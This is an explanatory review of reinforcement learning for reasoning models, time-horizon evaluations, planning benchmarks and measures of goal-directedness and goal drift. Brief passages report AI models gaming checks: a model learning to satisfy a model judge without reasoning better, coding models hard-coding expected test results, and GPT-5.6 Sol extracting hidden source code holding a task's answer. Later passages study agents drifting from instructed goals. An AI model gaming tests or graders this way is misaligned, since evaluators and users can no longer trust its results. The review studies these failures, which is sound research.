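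R1 also varies how much it writes. On problems from 2024 competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest, and solved 61.8% overall. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Sampling 64 answers from GPT-4o and taking a vote raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek argues that this helps less than one long attempt, which can build on its earlier steps, because independent attempts cannot use each other's work. This is plausible, although the two models differ in many other ways.

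DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero's method more directly by splitting answers into parts and running Monte Carlo tree search over them. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the researchers limited how far the search could extend each position, and it got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second network to judge unfinished answers, and this network was hard to train well enough for the system to keep improving.

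Rewarding each step of the reasoning was no easier. It is often unclear what counts as one step, and judging whether a step is correct requires either a lot of human labour or another model. When DeepSeek used a model as the judge, the model being trained learned to score well without reasoning better.

DeepSeek warns that its failures with these methods do not show that they can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported an average of 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record for that size at the time. Even so, R1 shows that a model can learn strong written reasoning without a tree-search program in training or use.

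### New ability or better odds?

R1-Zero's gain has two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to solve new problems, or made it more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

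1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. A high pass@256 can therefore include problems that the model nearly always gets wrong.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts. The trained models usually won at one attempt, but their starting models caught up and overtook them as k grew. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set:

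| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

One study concludes that training on rewards draws out abilities the base model already has and gradually narrows their range. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model also solved 19 of them.

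Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, since an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that both models had produced valid solutions to most of them. The same pattern appeared on coding tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

The narrowing is less consistent than the headline result suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the competition problems, three of the six did at least as well as the base model. The clear losses came with longer training on the same 2,000 problems. Even that longer training used only about 460,000 sampled answers, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained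 at a larger scale would overtake the base model.

They explain the limit by first noting that there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go. A network that starts from random play can discover good Go moves by trial and error, but a language model has to start from text that its base model is likely to produce, and most departures from such text are nonsense. Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never produces. Miłosz and colleagues' chess network had a similar problem with moves that it rarely tried.

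Imitating a stronger model avoids this. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on R1's written answers beat its base model at every k. In DeepSeek's comparison, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on the AIME when trained on R1's answers and 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead.

### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds no new ability. It tracked individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model also stopped solving others, so the total could fall despite these gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it almost never solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updating on problems it already solved frequently could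 lower pass@256. The paper attributes the narrowing to training too long on easy problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a model can exceed its base model's abilities if the training follows a curriculum.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position. A long solution works only if every step is correct, so small improvements to familiar steps multiply. If a problem needs 30 steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.7, it succeeds about twice in 100,000 attempts, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the probability to 0.95, the model succeeds 21% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice. Whether training created the ability or drew it out therefore depends partly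 on how many attempts the model is allowed.

Theoretical work from later in the year explains why coverage can shrink. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without exploration from outside, training mostly reweights answers the model already produces. This helps on easy problems, but the model needs to keep its answers varied to solve harder ones. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift in probability between strategies that many problems share. It proves that once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must make the model less likely to solve at least one problem.

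For instance, suppose algebra solves 80% of problems, diagrams solve the rest, and the model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and with 256 attempts it solves practically every problem. If training makes it use algebra 99.9% of the time, pass@1 rises to 80%. But 256 attempts now include a diagram only 23% of the time, so pass@256 falls to about 85%. This example accounts well for the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. It can't show that training never creates a strategy, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

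### Is reward the model's goal?

Training on checked answers selects for behaviour that earns reward, but the finished network may be pursuing something else. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He expects that reinforcement learning will not usually produce one.

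Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot works out that the button causes this strengthening and that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened only its decisions about rubbish, and a robot that trained itself to press buttons would leave the rubbish on the floor.

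Turner argues that even if training keeps whatever earns the most reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In R1-Zero's training, a model that pursued reward and one that pursued correct answers could earn the same score. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent earns the same reward whether it seeks doors or red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not generally aim to maximise it. In DeepSeek's algorithm, as in Turner's description, the reward only determines the size and direction of the update and is not an input to the network.

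Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, as DeepSeek's does, and says he had not analysed models that first learned from text. This is a large gap, because a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning about how to get a high score could therefore appear early, and training could then strengthen it whenever it worked.

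Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, an objection reported in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. This is clearest for systems that plan, such as AlphaZero, whose search uses the training objective to choose moves. R1 has no such search built around it, so it would have to have learned one.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "target" both for what training maximises and for what the trained network aims at. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that the two separate when training stops, because the deployed system still acts but no longer learns from feedback. In a system that keeps learning, acting and learning continue together.

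Cheating does not by itself show that a model seeks reward. A coding model that writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem may be seeking reward, trying to pass the tests, or repeating a habit that was rewarded in training. Turner's definition suggests a better experiment, in which the model must choose between leaving the task undone for a higher reward and finishing it for no reward. A remark about reward in the model's written reasoning would not settle whether it seeks reward, because the model could have learned to write such remarks from its training text.

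## How far do these systems get on long tasks, and where does outside search still help?

Repairing a large program can take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. LeCun's calculation for accumulating errors also applies here. If steps are independent and a system gets each one right with probability p, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time.

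Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from it than LeCun did. They solve for the number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of completing the whole task (s = 0.5), a system with 99% accuracy per step can handle about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can handle about 693. The two would score almost the same on a test with one-step questions.

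A system can get further on long tasks if it repairs its mistakes. Suppose it goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and undoes nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, so its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Repair works less well for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

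Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when there is nothing to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the prompt contained a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce that result, and the model started out more accurate than that, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

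Part of the cause was the length of the input, but the models also did worse when the input contained their own mistakes. To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct record, but they too got worse after a faulty one. A good predictor should behave this way, since a page of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. For the same reason, a simulator given a beginner's position would continue to play like a beginner.

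Qwen3 models that reason in writing didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever text they are given. Another possibility is that each turn gets a fresh start because the earlier reasoning is no longer in the input. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason in writing, which somewhat supports the second explanation.

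Written reasoning made an even larger difference when one prompt listed all the words. Without it, no model tested could add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy, including models with over 600 billion parameters. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models. The task is also artificial, because a sum can be split into parts and real work rarely comes with the plan supplied.

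### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures longer and more realistic tasks by how long they take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may finish much faster than the expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

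1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages their successful times, using the geometric mean, and estimates the length of tasks that lack reliable timings.
2. A scaffold, the program that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, has the model attempt each task six times.
3. METR scores the attempts, checks them for cheating, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time.
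4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

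Compounding error alone would not produce these results. If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and its chance of completing an eight-hour task would be 9%. It fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant rate predicts. Tasks clearly differ in more than length. Among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

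### From two hours to a working week

| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

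The figures for 2026 are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed how long many of them would take a human. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November, and its task set includes much longer tasks. The figure for Astra comes from press coverage of that update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for both that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

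ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

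Cheating is a newer measurement problem. METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Agents also do much worse on ordinary work than on these tasks, which a program can score. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate was 35%. That would put the 50% horizon at a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,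 Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Part of the gap seems to come from weak judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Training on answers that a program can check probably helps least with this kind of task, since no program can check whether an evaluation is worth running.

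Much of the horizon also depends on the model being able to reason in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on short problems without letting it reason in text, and estimated its 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The problems differ from METR's, so dividing one horizon by the other wouldn't show how much written reasoning contributes. Still, even 15 minutes of expert work is a lot for a model that has to answer immediately, though it is far less than a week.

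### Stacking blocks under other names

Time horizons measure whether a model finishes a task, which depends partly on knowing how to program. Blocksworld, a puzzle used by researchers in automated planning, is a purer test of planning. A hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a required pattern. Programs have solved such puzzles by explicit search for decades.

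Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues included Blocksworld, a set of problems about stacking blocks, in PlanBench, a collection of planning tests introduced in 2022. GPT-4 later solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. When the researchers renamed everything but kept the rules the same, so that picking up a block might be called "attack", GPT-4 solved fewer than one in twenty. They concluded that it was mostly retrieving plans that looked right for stacking blocks. A search program would be unaffected by the renaming, because it uses only the rules about which action is allowed when.

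Their proposed remedy, called LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with an external checker. The model proposes a full plan, and the checker simulates it. If an action breaks a rule or the plan misses the goal, the checker reports the fault and the model tries again. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of ordinary Blocksworld problems, though the gain was much smaller on the renamed version. The checker has an explicit objective, and the loop is a simple search in which the model generates candidate plans and the checker rejects those that fail. Because the checker can't produce plans itself, the loop doesn't help if the model never proposes a good one.

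Reasoning models narrowed the gap without a checker. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved only about 24% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. A standard planning program solved everything in the main test, taking a fraction of a second per problem. A year later Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a strong planning program, on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Scrambling the names still lowered its score, but by less than for earlier models.

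The remaining drop in performance is consistent with reasoning models searching. A model that searches in text has to track every object by name, and meaningless names make mistakes more likely, as they would for a person working with pencil and paper. Reasoning models no longer show the near-total collapse that was the best evidence that language models could only recall plans.

### Proofs with and without a checker

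Mathematics has the same two approaches. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so a program can check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for such proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

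In July 2025, general language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, a gold-medal score. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limits, without needing a formal language or a tree of checked proof steps. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the problems were different and the models were a year newer. The 2025 systems may also have used outside search, as Google said that its model explored several lines of thought in parallel before answering. OpenAI has since claimed, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines.

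A proof checker helps most by providing certainty that each step is valid. If each step of a written proof independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, a 200-step proof is sound only 37% of the time, and a reader has to find the flaw. Lean rejects wrong steps, so errors take time to fix but do not accumulate. The statement translated into Lean can still differ from the one people meant. The approaches also combine well, since a model can draft a proof in prose and then translate it into Lean for checking.

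### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Plan checkers and proof search add an objective and a search to the model. In other cases, a scaffold makes a very large difference without adding either. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The prompt doesn't include the rules or the objective, so the model has to infer both from play.

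In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only what it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
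|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter saves the model from rediscovering what it had already worked out, but it doesn't list moves or score positions. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so the record of the conversation may account for much of the gain.

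TNW's headline is overstated, however. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% in the Standard harness, where only the model differed. In July, OpenAI had tried retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations. These changes tripled its scores and let it finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, but it still scored far below Astra.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A program that tried moves blindly until something worked would need far more actions. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations.

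In a further test, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote search algorithms and planners for the games. For one maze game with guards and patrols, it began with a program to find routes, added others for combat and for the patrols' movements, and compared their predictions with what happened. So an explicit search ran outside the network, but Astra wrote it itself during the task.

### Is a loop with tools an agent design?

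A typical scaffold sends the task and the record so far to the model, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to the record, and repeats until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished or the budget runs out. The scaffold has no utility function and doesn't compare actions. Whether it still counts as an agent design depends on which features of the textbook agent one considers essential.

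On Karnofsky's account of tools and agents, the loop does count, because it carries out what the model recommends. Without it, a language model can describe how to repair a program but can't make the repair. The model also needs the loop to return the results of each action so that it can adjust to changes in the world, which is half of what goal-directed behaviour means. Engineers can also build an objective into the loop. A scaffold that keeps running until all the tests pass has a rule for scoring outcomes, even if the only scores are pass and fail.

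The case against is that the loop doesn't choose what to do. The same few lines of code can run a strong model, a weak one or a random number generator, on whatever task someone types in. Unlike A*, a scaffold doesn't need a scoring rule to run. On this view, the scaffold mainly carries out actions and stores notes, so the objective and any search must be in the prompt, the network or the text the model writes.

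| Outside program | Scores outcomes? | Compares alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop with tools and notes | Only if someone adds tests | No |
| Provider Adapter | No | No |
| Plan checker | Yes, against the rules and the goal | One plan after another |
| AlphaProof's proof search | Yes, a proof passes or fails | Yes, in a tree |

The stronger case is that goal-directed behaviour does not need an explicit objective and search at run time. Long tasks do need something outside the network to carry out actions and keep a record, but that requirement is much weaker than the one Yudkowsky or LeCun had in mind. Astra's code supports their position better, because a model with no planner built around it wrote one when it had the means.

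## How can goal-directedness be measured apart from capability?

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. A time horizon can't separate these causes, because it depends only on which tasks a model finishes. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model that can't estimate a length accurately needs better training, while one that can but stops after a single reading may only need a different prompt. The distinction also matters for safety. Everitt and colleagues point out that an AI system, however capable, would use unethical or unsafe means to reach a long-term goal only if it were excessively goal-directed.

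### Two blocks out of three

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares what the model achieved with what its own abilities would have allowed:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result an agent with the same relevant abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model.

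Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random average 15 cm. The three blocks together average 22.5 cm and the shortest averages 6.25, so a builder who knew every height would average 16.25. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.0 but its towers average only 15.6, its score is

(15.6 − 15) / (16.0 − 15) = 0.6

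Another model might build equally tall towers but measure so badly that 15.6 is the best it could do. That model scores 1.

Finding R_c is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts and test the model on each part separately. For the tower, they ask the model to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights, picks the two blocks that look tallest and records the tower's true height. R_c is the average of these heights over 10,000 repetitions.

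This method assumes that the model makes a full effort on the small tasks. If it could have reached 16.2 cm but was careless on the separate test as well, its true score would be 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A score well below 1 is therefore fairly good evidence of unused ability, but a score of 1 is weaker evidence of full effort.

### One reading per block

The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one reading each, a 9 cm block looks shorter than an 8 cm block about 20% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block reduces this to less than 1%.

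Besides this information-gathering task, Everitt and colleagues used three others:

- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of as nearly equal height as possible.
- Plan and execute: build those towers move by move, with a 20% chance that a move is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the task.
- Combined: do the same without being told the heights.

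In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Most did not make full use of their abilities, even on tasks with five or fewer blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so.

The models failed mainly by taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The larger task's longer input did not explain this drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

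GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement themselves.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Their persistence in rebuilding a tower that kept falling followed a similar order, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement fell far short of closing the gap between its results and what its capabilities allowed.

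A low score does not necessarily mean that a model has no goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. For example, developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times.

Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason in writing, but these often made up the environment's responses, which prevented a systematic test. Their results therefore leave out the type of model that now does best on long tasks. Other researchers have used different methods to test newer models, including GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trading simulation.

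### Mice and cheese

A different approach starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* by asking how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

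Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. To allow for imperfect mice, the prediction has an adjustable strength β:

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

When β is 0, the formula gives 50%, and as β grows the probability approaches 100%. If the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts 80%. The formula's average log probability for the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions.

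This measure does not correct for ability. The table applies both measures to four invented mice, and each mouse's result is the share of trials in which it reaches the cheese.

| Mouse | Reaches cheese | Could reach it | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked nose, full effort | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Good nose, little effort | 80% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
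| Good nose, full effort | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Good nose, always runs away | 0% | 100% | 0.69 | −1 |

The last mouse scores 0.69 on the predictive measure because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it.

The predictive measure doesn't require anyone to know the goal beforehand. An algorithm can try many utility functions and keep the one that predicts the behaviour best. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff, where they widened the rewarded area from one square to as many as four. This made the task easier and lowered the agent's score for the official reward, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest rewarded squares and a narrower goal predicted its route better than the official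 one did.

The result depends heavily on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If researchers leave out the variable the system's behaviour is aimed at, the score can be misleadingly low.

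The measure also can't always distinguish a means from an end. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. So far the experiments cover only small grids, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

### Right moves on a wrong map

Both measures use behaviour alone. An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings, and its activations may show this. Arghal and colleagues studied this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that chose fewer optimal moves in larger and denser mazes but did equally well on rotated or reflected grids.

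The model succeeded in every run when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the exit, but a useless key sometimes distracted it. When two equally short routes led to the exit and only one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. In those mazes, it succeeded 71.4% of the time with the key and 75.5% without it. Everitt and colleagues' formula would count this drop as a loss of goal-directedness, since the key doesn't remove any ability the model needs.

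Other wrong moves may be reasonable given the model's internal map of the maze. To test this, the researchers worked out the best moves on the rough map that their probe had decoded before the model began to reason, in which the positions of the agent and the exit were blurred. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in fairly open ones. This suggests that many of the errors come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the exit.

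One reason for caution is that two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good, so a wrong move has a fair chance of looking right on an inaccurate map. Another is that the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one did. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the exit, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did, but the extra positions also make it easier for any move to count as right.

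After the model reasoned in writing, the probes decoded the map less accurately (60%, down from 75%) but predicted the next move better. Plans of five or more moves were easier to decode before the reasoning, though the decoder still rarely got every move right. A larger decoder did no better overall, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the maze itself.

The researchers' attempts to change the model's moves by altering its activations leave open whether the map guides those moves. The attempts worked only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different maze, so it doesn't show that the model uses the map the probe found.

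### Drifting away from a goal

An agent may pursue a goal fully at the start of a task and abandon it later. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) tested for this by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. Stocks with higher profits also had higher emissions, so the model couldn't pursue both high profits and low emissions. News articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to switch.

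The drift score compares each model's performance under pressure with its own performance in an undisturbed run. If a model puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. This partly controls for ability, because a model that invests poorly does badly in both runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted from their goals in testing. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for models told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Telling the models to ignore everything else reduced drift significantly.

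In a harder test, the models were told to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later, and then return to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch back. But when it was under pressure after the longest profit phase, it often failed to sell the high-emission stocks it already held.

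The models drifted when their input was full of examples of their own earlier behaviour. Forgetting a distant instruction was not the main cause, because most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length. The models were also able to sort out the portfolio, since drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase when their history was cleared but their stocks were kept. When Arike and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with random strings, more of these strings led to higher drift scores. They treat this as only suggestive evidence that the models were copying a pattern, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. Copying would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more mistakes when their input contains their earlier ones.

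Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and none drifted noticeably over 30 rounds. Each model then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that doesn't reason in writing continued to drift. Models that reason in writing resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

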